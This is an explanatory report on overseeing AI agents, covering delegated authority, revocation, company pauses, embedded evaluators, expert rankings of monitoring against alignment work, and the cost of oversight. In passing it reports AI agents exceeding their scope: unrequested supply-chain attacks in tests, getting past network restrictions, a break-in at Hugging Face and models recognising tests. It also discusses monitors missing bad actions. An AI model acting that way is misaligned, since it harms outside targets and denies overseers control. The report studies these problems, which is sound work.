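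Checking an agent's authority is harder still when two companies have never dealt with each other. In one example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent places an order with a new supplier. The supplier has to establish which company runs the agent, whether it may place this order, which employee it represents and whether anyone has withdrawn its authority. Existing methods assume that the companies have already exchanged security keys or that the supplier can query the manufacturer's server during the request. Chen and colleagues want the supplier to decide without that query and still be guaranteed to learn of any withdrawal within a fixed time.

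Withdrawing authority is slow even within one company. OAuth's standard procedure cancels one token at a time. If a security team has to cancel 5,000 tokens and the server handles ten requests a second, the job takes more than eight minutes. An agent that makes a payment every five seconds could make 100 payments in that time. There is also no standard command to cancel everything connected with one task, so a user who tells an assistant to forget about a planned trip cannot be sure that every permission for the trip has ended.

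Spending limits that several agents share raise a similar problem. Chen and colleagues describe a traveller who allows a total of 100 units for a trip, with separate agents booking the flight and the hotel. If the flight costs 60 and the hotel 55, each booking is under the limit, but the total is 115. When the agents belong to different companies, no standard method lets them draw on a common balance. The coordinating agent could give each a fixed share, but the flight agent might then find no ticket within its share while the hotel agent had money left over.

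A public register could help answer some of these questions. According to Bengio and colleagues, a 2026 guide from China's internet regulator calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. The supplier could use it to find out who was responsible for the purchasing agent, but not whether the agent was allowed to place this order. Keeping the register up to date would also be difficult, because some systems create agents for a single task and delete them soon afterwards. The FCA plans to develop a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority with firms, other regulators and AI companies.

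### What AI companies decide for themselves

AI companies currently make the most important decisions about their most capable systems. They choose who may use a model, who may inspect it and when to stop it.

#### Access in tiers

Under tiered access, a company makes different capabilities of a model available to different users. OpenAI uses this approach for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI has said it plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

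This arrangement can help defenders as well as restrain attackers. Automated filters often fail to distinguish the two, as when Kramár and colleagues' probes misclassified legitimate security questions. If a company can verify that a user works on a hospital's security team, it can loosen its filters for that user alone. But this depends on reliable identity checks, and a stolen account gives the thief the same access as its owner.

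Tiered access also does little about a model that exceeds a trusted user's instructions. The Next Web reports that AISI tested an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack against targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model therefore needs closer monitoring when users have full access, however carefully the company has vetted them.

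#### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI restricted its own work several times in 2026. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

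Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. An invoice agent with this fault might issue payments when it had permission only to draft them.

These decisions are evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for the sake of safety. OpenAI had the test results and the power to act on them, and it acted before customers received the model. Outsiders know much less. The Reuters report does not establish how often the model overstepped or how much overstepping OpenAI would have accepted. Press accounts also differ on the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past network restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents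 involving US government websites.

Cancelling a release also protects only the public, because a company's own staff may keep using the model. The main incidents of 2026 arose from internal use. OpenAI's September pause was more relevant to that risk because it applied inside the company.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

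Embedded evaluators could learn about a problem much earlier than a regulator that has to request documents. They might see an alert on the day it arrives and ask why staff had dismissed it. But access alone doesn't give them the power to stop an AI system. Their influence will depend on whether they can publish their findings or contact a regulator without the company's permission. It will also depend on whether the company can remove them, because evaluators may hesitate to report bad news if it can do so freely.

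### Whether outsiders should have the final say

The main argument for outside authority is that companies lose money and time when they stop, and can change their own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company without such a lead can reasonably argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival overtake it. A rule that also binds its rivals would weaken that argument, at least among the companies the rule covers.

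A request from outside can also prompt a company to search more thoroughly and find things it had missed. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident, which its own search had overlooked, while collecting records for METR, though one case is not much evidence.

#### Cost and delay

Supervising agents requires people who understand both the technology and the business. The FCA hopes to use AI to reduce some of this work. It is developing an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms, according to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA will then have to oversee its own agent, and a mistake could affect thousands of firms at once.

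Delay is a serious objection to requiring outside approval for an emergency stop. If a finance manager had to wait an hour for a regulator's permission, an agent that makes a payment every five seconds would make another 720. The operator needs the power to stop an agent without asking anyone first.

The objection is weaker for releases and restarts, when the agent isn't yet running. When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July, an outside reviewer with power over the restart could have asked for proof that the new restrictions worked. The review might have delayed useful research by several days, but the attack on Hugging Face began less than a week after the tests resumed. For a low-risk agent, such as one that sorts e-mail, the burden of a review could outweigh the harm it prevents.

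#### Secrecy and surveillance

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. An evaluator could learn trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers might help criminals. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning that commercial sensitivities can also hinder joint tests of different companies' agents. But companies can publish some facts without revealing these details. For example, OpenAI could let an evaluator report how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope while keeping the tasks confidential.

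The privacy of people who come into contact with agents is harder to protect. The records an overseer needs may contain employees' messages, customers' bank details and the names of people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Chen and colleagues analyse such people separately, because an agent's user cannot consent on their behalf. Google acknowledges in its guidance on agents that the records also become a target for thieves.

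Regulators could hold less personal information by routinely collecting only records of permissions, refusals and stops, and requesting the full logs after an incident. However, they would be less likely to notice a harmful action that the company had permitted and its monitor had missed.

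## How researchers rank oversight against other safety work

Oversight research competes for money and staff with other safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend). Two groups of experts have scored these kinds of work against one another, an international conference has listed priorities, and two broader surveys have asked related questions. Some parts of oversight rank near the top of the experts' scores and others far down, and the results depend heavily on what people were asked to compare.

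### Monitoring agents in a survey of 105 areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists where a modest sum would do the most to prevent severe harm. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey listed 105 areas of technical research in 20 categories. Participants picked the categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

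An area's importance is its average rating on the statement that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Its tractability is its average rating on the statement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score is 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement, which left 76.

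Oversight and monitoring of agents ranked fourth, with a score of 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.70. The survey described this area as building automated tools to track what agents do. The table compares it with the top-ranked area and with others related to oversight or alignment.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
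| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 20 | Testing which tools are safe to give agents | 4.11 (9) | 3.89 (9) | 15.99 |
| 26 | Keeping agents aligned when goals are vague | 4.17 (6) | 3.67 (6) | 15.28 |
| 32 | Debate between models, judged by people | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 33 | Security monitoring and incident response | 3.86 (7) | 3.71 (7) | 14.33 |
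| 39 | Finding out what a model knows but does not report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 57 | Interaction between people and AI | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 11.20 |
| 69 | Training models on feedback from other models | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |

The survey's "scalable oversight" category covers methods, such as debate and feedback from other models, for training models on tasks that people find hard to judge. Despite the name, these are alignment methods and have little to do with monitoring deployed systems.

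#### How firm the fourth place is

Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, and they largely agreed with each other. Only one set of answers fits the published averages and variances. In that set, seven people strongly agreed that the work is important, one agreed and one was neutral. Three strongly agreed that it is tractable, five agreed and one was neutral.

Even fewer people rated the areas ranked above the monitoring of agents. Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, with three raters, and tests for deception and similar behaviour came third, with four. Either area would have dropped below monitoring if a single rater had scored it one point lower on either statement. Among areas that at least five people rated on both statements, monitoring comes first. Its exact rank therefore means little, but its position near the top looks fairly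 secure for this group of respondents.

It is harder to say whether the group is a fair sample. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in the listed areas and let them choose what to rate, so many of the nine probably work on agents. Researchers may overrate their own field, and the survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether these nine did. But the ten people who rated debate could have had the same bias, and they gave debate a much lower score. The bias explains the ranking only if people who study agents are more prone to it than people who study alignment.

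Comparisons within a category partly avoid this problem, because mostly the same people rated every area in it. Monitoring scored highest of the four areas in the category on agents, at 19.70, followed by testing tools (15.99), keeping agents aligned when goals are vague (15.28), and studying how agents learn and pursue goals over time (13.04). People who know about agents saw more promise in monitoring them than in the two areas closest to alignment. This is the survey's best evidence on the choice between monitoring and alignment work, though it comes from at most nine people.

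The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they included only areas averaging at least 4 on both measures, but the areas ranked 11th and 12th have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. The list also omits two areas that meet the rule, ranked 16th and 19th. Applying the rule correctly still gives 15 areas, and the monitoring of agents stays fourth.

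#### Important work that $10 million would not finish

Access control has the largest gap between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75) of any area. The product of the two scores is about 13, which ranks it 44th, below debate. Only four people rated it, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In this survey, access control mostly means protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from people who might copy them, so the result doesn't show how researchers rank work on agents' permissions. The description mentions narrow interfaces to the weights and requiring several people to approve access. A company could do all of this and still let its invoice agent pay the wrong supplier. The closest match to permissioning is testing agents' tools, which came 20th.

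The low tractability score also depends on the budget in the question, which was $10 million over two years. Someone who believes a secure data centre needs $200 million and five years should disagree that the smaller budget would achieve much, even if they are certain the larger project would succeed. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for this kind of security work.

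Research areas on the human side of oversight ranked low or were not scored. Research on how people and AI systems work together, which would include better approval prompts, ranked 57th. Auditing received too few ratings to score, as did every other area in the accountability category. Of the 43 participants who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, which may partly explain these results. The area ranked fourth covers software that monitors agents, so its rank is little evidence of the value of studying the people who receive the alarms, such as the finance manager.

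### Permissions in a ranking of security projects

A second ranking does cover agents' permissions. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) first used interviews to list about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work on it.

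Workshop participants gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the wording of the scoring guide. A top mark therefore counts ten times as much as the mark below it. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term shares the credit. If 19 groups already work on a problem, a new project gets one-twentieth of the value.

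| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Secure hardware for running models (confidential computing) | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk-management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Guidance on responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
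| Online hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Permission frameworks, which are ways to set and audit in detail what agents may do to outside systems, ranked third in importance out of 68 projects but were not among the ten most cost-effective. A hub of resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, even though participants thought it had little importance, because it would be cheap and few others are building one.

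#### Why permission frameworks score so low on value

The risk-management framework for agents is also a form of oversight, since it would cover continuous monitoring, withdrawing an agent's privileges and reversing its actions. It ranked 11th in importance and fifth in cost-effectiveness. Permission frameworks are about 1.4 times as important on this scale, but their cost-effectiveness is 28 times lower. The formula's denominator, calculated by dividing importance by cost-effectiveness, is about 39 for the risk-management framework and roughly 1,500 for permission frameworks.

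The gap must therefore come from effort, the number of existing projects, or both. The ranking tables give only the combined result, so a reader cannot tell whether permission frameworks are extremely hard to build or many groups are already building them. The difference matters to a funder, because the money might achieve nothing if the frameworks are that hard to build, and the work might succeed without it if many groups are already involved.

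Sharing the credit equally also seems a poor fit for permissions. Suppose 19 companies each record what an agent may do in their own format, and none can read the others' rules. A twentieth incompatible format would add little, but a common format that connected the other 19 could be worth more than any of them. The formula would discount both projects equally. Since what this field lacks is often an agreed standard between organisations, the score of 0.03 probably undervalues projects to create one.

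The project's place in the importance ranking also depends heavily on individual ratings. The published average and spread imply that 12 people rated permission frameworks, with five giving the top mark, five the next and two the middle one. If one of the five who gave the top mark had chosen the next one down, the average would have fallen to 38.50 and the project would have tied for fifth place. If one more person had given the top mark, it would have come first. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. Even so, ten of the 12 experts gave permission frameworks one of the top two marks.

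#### The commercial interests behind the list

Several authors declare that they could gain from the paper's recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them founded it and hold shares. The paper recommends more security testing, auditing protocols and technical standards. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for agents. He and his company could benefit from the recommendations on permission frameworks and risk management.

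Irregular's staff also helped to design the interviews and the workshop, so they had some influence over what participants discussed. The scores came from the workshop and the seven effort raters, and RAND, the research institute that worked with Irregular on the study, told its peer reviewers about the conflicts and asked them to look for bias. These arrangements make it less likely that anyone skewed the scores. They offer less protection against bias in how the projects were chosen and worded, or in who was invited, since the organisers relied on their professional networks. Auditing, which is one of Irregular's own services, did well, and that finding should be confirmed by a group with no commercial interest in the result.

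### An international list without an order

The Singapore Consensus is mainly an agenda for technical research. Its 2025 edition divided the field into three areas that follow the stages of a system's life. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe harm could be. Development covers specifying, designing and checking a system, which includes most alignment research. Control covers monitoring and intervention once the system is running.

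The 2026 edition, based on a May meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that get past the other safeguards. The organisers said they added it because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. In the invoice example, societal resilience would include a bank's ability to recover stolen money and a shared system for reporting what went wrong.

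Oversight spans several of these areas. Monitoring and stopping an agent fall under control, confining it to a sandbox falls under development, giving outside auditors secure access to models falls under assessment, and the infrastructure for identifying agents falls under resilience. A government that funded only control would therefore leave out some of the tools its overseers need.

The agenda is good evidence that researchers from competing companies and countries accept control as a field in its own right, alongside development, but it is not evidence about which should get more money. The participants commented on drafts until they reached a text they could broadly support, and they did not vote on an order of priority. Documents written this way tend to grow, because people are less likely to object to adding a topic than to ranking it last.

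### Two surveys that asked something else

In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), 59 attendees rated whether their community should put more or fewer resources into various problems. The scale ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight lean towards less, while human use of AI to seize power averaged +0.78.

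Respondents may have thought alignment and oversight important despite these answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, so they hardly see the risk as trivial. Someone who considers misaligned AI the greatest danger can still answer "less" if work on it already gets most of the money. The question also did not say whether the total budget was fixed, and respondents who assumed it was had to choose "less" for one problem to choose "more" for another.

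Respondents were asked to choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth, while advocacy, policy and governance came near the top. Oversight was not one of the 14 fields, and different parts of it would fall under different fields. A better monitor would count as technical research, which ranked low, and a law on emergency stops would count as policy, which ranked high.

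The other survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), was much larger, with 4,260 responses from authors of AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. In one open question, respondents named the single thing about AI that worried them most. The researchers sorted the answers into about 50 topics, assigning each answer to up to three.

Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Alignment and control, counted as one topic, accounted for 4.0%, existential risk for 3.4%, and a lack of human oversight in decisions for 1.9%. Researchers were naming harms, and oversight is a remedy, so the 1.9% doesn't measure how many of them think oversight is important. Someone who fears criminals may well support checks on who can use a powerful model, and someone who fears blind trust in AI (3.0%) may want better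 human review.

The survey does establish that the specialists in the other studies are unusual, since most AI researchers, at least in 2024, did not put loss of control at the top of their worries. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The summit survey found a similar split on a narrower question, with people who expected such systems by 2032 leaning towards spending more on misaligned AI and those who expected them later leaning towards spending less. Disagreements over priorities are thus partly disagreements about what AI will be able to do and when.

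### Whether alignment or oversight should come first

None of these surveys asked whether to correct a system's goals first or to build ways to monitor and stop it first, a question that divides many researchers. Both approaches reduce harm. If an agent attempts A harmful actions and oversight misses a share m of them, A × m get through. Suppose an invoice agent attempts 100 bad payments in a year and the company's safeguards miss 20% of them, so 20 go out. Halving the attempts through better alignment would cut that number to 10, and so would halving the share missed through better oversight. In this simple model, neither approach automatically comes first, and the money should go to whichever halving costs less.

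The argument for alignment is that m, the share of bad actions the monitor misses, may not stay at 20%. Oversight requires a person or a monitor who can recognise a bad action, and that gets harder as systems work faster and on more difficult problems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, writes down less of its reasoning than the model before it. Suppose a new model attempts only 50 bad payments, but the monitor now misses 60% of them. Then 30 go out, more than before, even though the model behaves better. If oversight keeps getting harder, safety will depend increasingly on A, the number of bad actions the model attempts, and a field that concentrated on monitors will have invested in a safeguard that becomes less effective. Good monitoring may also tempt a company to deploy a system that it would otherwise have withheld.

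Those who favour oversight can reply that nobody can reliably tell when alignment has succeeded, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A company that cannot measure A has reason to keep m low whatever its developers believe about the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and staff of the UK AI Security Institute have endorsed AI control, which is based on this reasoning.

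Oversight also helps with alignment, as when OpenAI turned failures from internal use into new tests and training. Without records of what agents do, developers would have to guess which faults to correct. Alignment helps oversight in turn, because many monitors are AI models, and a monitor with the wrong goals is of little use.

Some harm, such as a payment ordered with a stolen key, has nothing to do with the model's goals. Adding this to the formula gives (A + B) × m, where B is the number of harmful actions that come from people, stolen credentials or wrong records. Alignment in the sense of following instructions does not reduce B. If a company's agents are already well behaved, B may be larger than A, and then only oversight can reduce the total harm much.

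The dispute therefore depends largely on which systems people have in mind. For an agent that pays invoices in 2026, reviewers can still understand each action, stolen keys are a real threat, and oversight seems the better use of the next $10 million. For a future system whose plans no reviewer could follow, the case for alignment is much stronger, because m could approach 100% for the actions that matter most. Researchers can agree on this reasoning and still spend their money differently if some expect such a system within a few years and others expect it in 2050.

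The first ranking is also limited by its two-year time frame. O'Brien and colleagues' participants, who were judging two years of work, scored the monitoring of agents above debate. The gap was larger for tractability (4.22 against 3.50) than for importance (4.67 against 4.10). An approach that needs ten years to mature will score badly over two years, even if it is the one that eventually works.

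### How far the rankings agree

The two scored rankings overlap enough for a rough comparison, and they are more consistent than their headline results suggest. Both groups considered secure hardware for running models very important but hard to advance. O'Brien and colleagues scored it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, while Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance, with a cost-effectiveness of 0.02. Both groups rated incident response as less important but easier to improve. On agents, O'Brien and colleagues gave monitoring a high score, which fits the good result Gekker and colleagues reported for a risk-management framework that includes monitoring.

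Access control and permission frameworks do not belong on this list, although each ranks high in importance and low in value for money. Access control protects the model's weights from theft, while permission frameworks limit what an agent may do, and the experts marked them down for different reasons. O'Brien and colleagues' raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Gekker and colleagues' formula also lowered the score of permission frameworks for every group already working on them.

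That penalty matters for monitoring too. Fewer companies were selling or running monitors for agents when O'Brien and colleagues collected their answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since put large resources into them. If researchers ranked the work today and discounted what these companies already do, monitoring might fall several places even if no one thought it less important. Independent work, such as testing the companies' monitors or building tools for smaller firms, might fall less. Some respondents also preferred funders to support arrangements outside direct government control, because agent monitoring overlaps with ordinary surveillance.

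The other three sources neither confirm nor contradict this ranking, because the Singapore agenda does not rank its topics, the summit survey did not list oversight, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked about worries rather than safety work. All three, like O'Brien and colleagues' survey, gathered their views before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident might have led researchers to give higher ratings to monitoring, or to the people and procedures that decide how to respond to alarms.

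A more useful survey would ask the same people to divide a fixed budget across the whole list. It would separate monitoring, permissions, human review and emergency stops, tell participants roughly what companies already spend on each, and repeat the exercise with a larger budget and a longer period. If someone gave monitoring 40% of a $10 million two-year budget but only 10% of a $500 million ten-year budget, the answers would show whether that person thinks oversight matters more than alignment or only that it can be improved sooner, which the existing rankings cannot show.

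## How hard oversight is compared with building the system

People who call oversight harder than building an AI system may mean that it needs more scientific discovery, that it needs more money and labour, or that current practice is further from an adequate standard. Each claim can be true without the others. Checking account numbers against a supplier file requires no scientific discovery, but a company with thousands of suppliers may need several clerks to do it. No one knows how to build a monitor for plans that no expert understands, but such a monitor might be cheap to run. A company with all the knowledge and money it needs can still fall short of an adequate standard, for example by letting 50 agents share one password.

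### How AI researchers rate the alignment problem

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences several times since 2016. It shows some of them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the risks of highly advanced AI, then asks how hard the problem he describes is compared with other problems in AI and how valuable it is to work on today. The 2016 answers below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the later ones from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

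| Compared with other problems in AI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Easier or much easier | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Less or much less valuable | 63% | 40% | 30% |

The share who considered the problem harder than others rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and was still 57% in 2023. Far fewer thought it more valuable to work on. Someone can think a problem is very hard and conclude that work on it today would achieve little. O'Brien and colleagues' raters similarly scored access control high on importance and low on tractability.

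Russell's argument covers much more than oversight. He warns that designers may give a system a goal that doesn't match what people value, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, an agent told only to pay suppliers on time might also pay fraudulent invoices. Choosing the right goal is part of building the system. Russell also argues that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources to complete its task. This second point concerns oversight, because people need to be able to switch the system off.

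The question also leaves out most of the daily work of oversight, such as revoking stolen credentials, keeping logs and helping tired reviewers. It compares alignment with "other problems in AI" rather than with building a product. Because it doesn't define "hard", someone who thinks alignment needs a breakthrough and someone who thinks it needs a large budget would give the same answer.

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked about something closer to oversight, namely whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of 912 respondents thought this more likely than not. If the majority is right, a finance manager who wants to know why an agent chose a supplier will often have to work it out from the records.

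Answers to such surveys depend on the wording. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. In a different group, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. AI Impacts suggested that random differences between the groups might explain the discrepancy. But the medians were the same in 2023, when 1,321 people answered the broader question and 661 answered the narrower one, so chance is a less convincing explanation.

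A difference of a few points between years therefore means little. The 24-point rise after 2016 is harder to dismiss, because AI Impacts kept almost all of its questions the same. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) concludes that researchers have come to see Russell's problem as more important, urgent and difficult since 2016. In 2023, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six venues, up from two in 2022, but those from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest. Only 15% of those invited in 2023 took part.

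In a fourth survey, carried out in December 2024, 72% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The figure in 2016 was 49%. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who have the most experience of running advanced agents, were probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey because those companies now publish less.

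### Whether oversight needs new science

Some of the progress in building AI has come from resources that companies can buy. In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been under various conditions. The median answer was 25% less if half as many researchers had worked on AI over the previous decade, and 60% less if the price of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of five instead of the actual 20. Ideas mattered too, with a median answer of 50% less if algorithms had progressed half as much. These are guesses about what would have happened, but they suggest that a company can make a lot of progress by applying known methods on more and cheaper hardware.

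Oversight benefits less directly from additional computing. A larger model may be a better monitor, but it cannot identify who approved a payment if the log contains no names. Engineers already know how to build most of what is missing from the oversight of an invoice agent, including payment limits checked outside the model and separate credentials for each agent. Some problems still need research, such as getting models to reliably separate instructions from text they should only read.

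New discoveries are needed most for systems that outperform the people overseeing them. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who lead alignment teams at Anthropic, told the news site Transformer that this problem is still ahead (*No, alignment isn’t solved*). Leike said researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, expects many methods to start breaking down once models are far more capable than people.

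All three work on the problem professionally, so they might overrate its difficulty. But the same article describes parts of alignment as easier than researchers had feared, so they don't present everything as hard. Their claim is hard to test in advance. Researchers can have a weak model supervise a stronger one, or have two models debate in front of a less informed judge, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several such projects. A good result is some evidence that oversight will keep working as models improve, but human experts can still check the strong model in these experiments.

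Builders can usually tell whether they have succeeded more easily than overseers can. If a new model is supposed to write better software, its builders can run the software. An overseer checking an expert-looking plan for a hidden flaw may have no known correct answer to compare it with. Oversight researchers may therefore work for longer without knowing whether an idea is any good. This doesn't prove that oversight needs more new ideas than building does, because building a far more capable system may also require ideas that nobody has had.

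### Money and labour

Arb Research estimated the share of staff who work on safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The highest share was less than 5% and the lowest was less than 1%.

These are rough upper limits for a particular kind of work. Arb Research used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry in its review and says its writers are non-specialists in almost all of what the review covers. It counted technical work meant to stop future AI systems from doing large unintended harm, including alignment, but excluded misuse, policy, standards, highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity. The total could include an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions but would exclude one who protects the model from theft, so the share of staff who work on oversight could be higher or lower than the published figures.

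Figures for papers and spending are even less informative. The review organises about 800 links, but calculating a share of AI research from this would require counting the rest of the field in the same way. Arb Research puts Google DeepMind's total spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, but warns that this omits most of the real cost, such as computing for the company's Gemini models. A hypothetical £65 million safety budget would be 5% of the published total, but only 1% if the true total were £6.5 billion.

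Even an accurate figure for the share of staff working on safety would show how much companies choose to spend, not how much the work requires. Companies may put 3% of their staff on safety because the work is easy, because they cannot find more people, or because they prefer to spend the money on products. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets, not risks, currently determine what companies monitor. They compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

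*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an opinion essay, compares AI safety with older engineering projects by person-years of work. It concludes that AI safety seems harder than developing steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its guess is that 10% to 20% of the work is done, which would leave four to nine times as much still to do. These estimates are one writer's judgement, and they cover making advanced systems safe in general. Still, a project the size of Apollo would need far more than a few per cent of a few companies' staff.

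Counting only staff at AI companies also leaves out the people who oversee agents elsewhere. A developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but each customer must review its own agents' work for as long as it uses them. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 10,000 companies use it. If each company needs two reviewers at $60,000 a year, they cost $1.2 billion a year in total, which is more than the training cost. Automated monitors have become cheaper, but employing people to investigate their alarms still costs at least as much as before.

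People who oversee AI systems may come under the same strain as computer security analysts. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, these analysts face thousands of alerts a day, and 71% of the professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. The security industry also had decades to develop shared tools and standards, while companies are deploying AI agents much faster. Although nobody has yet added up what customers spend on oversight, it could therefore cost more than building the system in the long run, even if the safety teams at AI companies stay small.

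### The pace of capability

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. It estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, a 17-fold increase in a year.

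The horizon's exact growth rate is uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires 80% success. At that rate, the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year. The horizon of the latest models is also uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

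Measures of oversight cover only short periods and give mixed results. Anthropic sharply reduced the computation its classifiers need between two versions, while GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Each comparison has only two data points, and the two comparisons involve different companies and tasks.

A fair comparison would need an oversight test that researchers repeat with every major model. They could plant the same kinds of bad action each time, keep the false-positive rate fixed and record how many of the bad actions a monitor and its human reviewers miss. They would also have to make the bad actions harder as agents improve, or the test would become outdated, as METR's tasks have. Until such results exist, the claim that capability is outpacing oversight rests on a well-measured rise in capability and scattered evidence about oversight.

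### Averages and rare failures

A product can succeed because of its average performance, but a single mistake can mean that oversight has failed. A company might buy an agent that handles 95% of invoices correctly and passes the rest to clerks, because the time it saves covers the cost of the clerks. But if the agent sends the company's savings to a thief in one payment, oversight has failed, even if the agent paid 10,000 other invoices correctly.

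Suppose an agent takes one unauthorised action in every 1,000, and each action is independent of the others. The chance that it takes none in 1,000 actions is:

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

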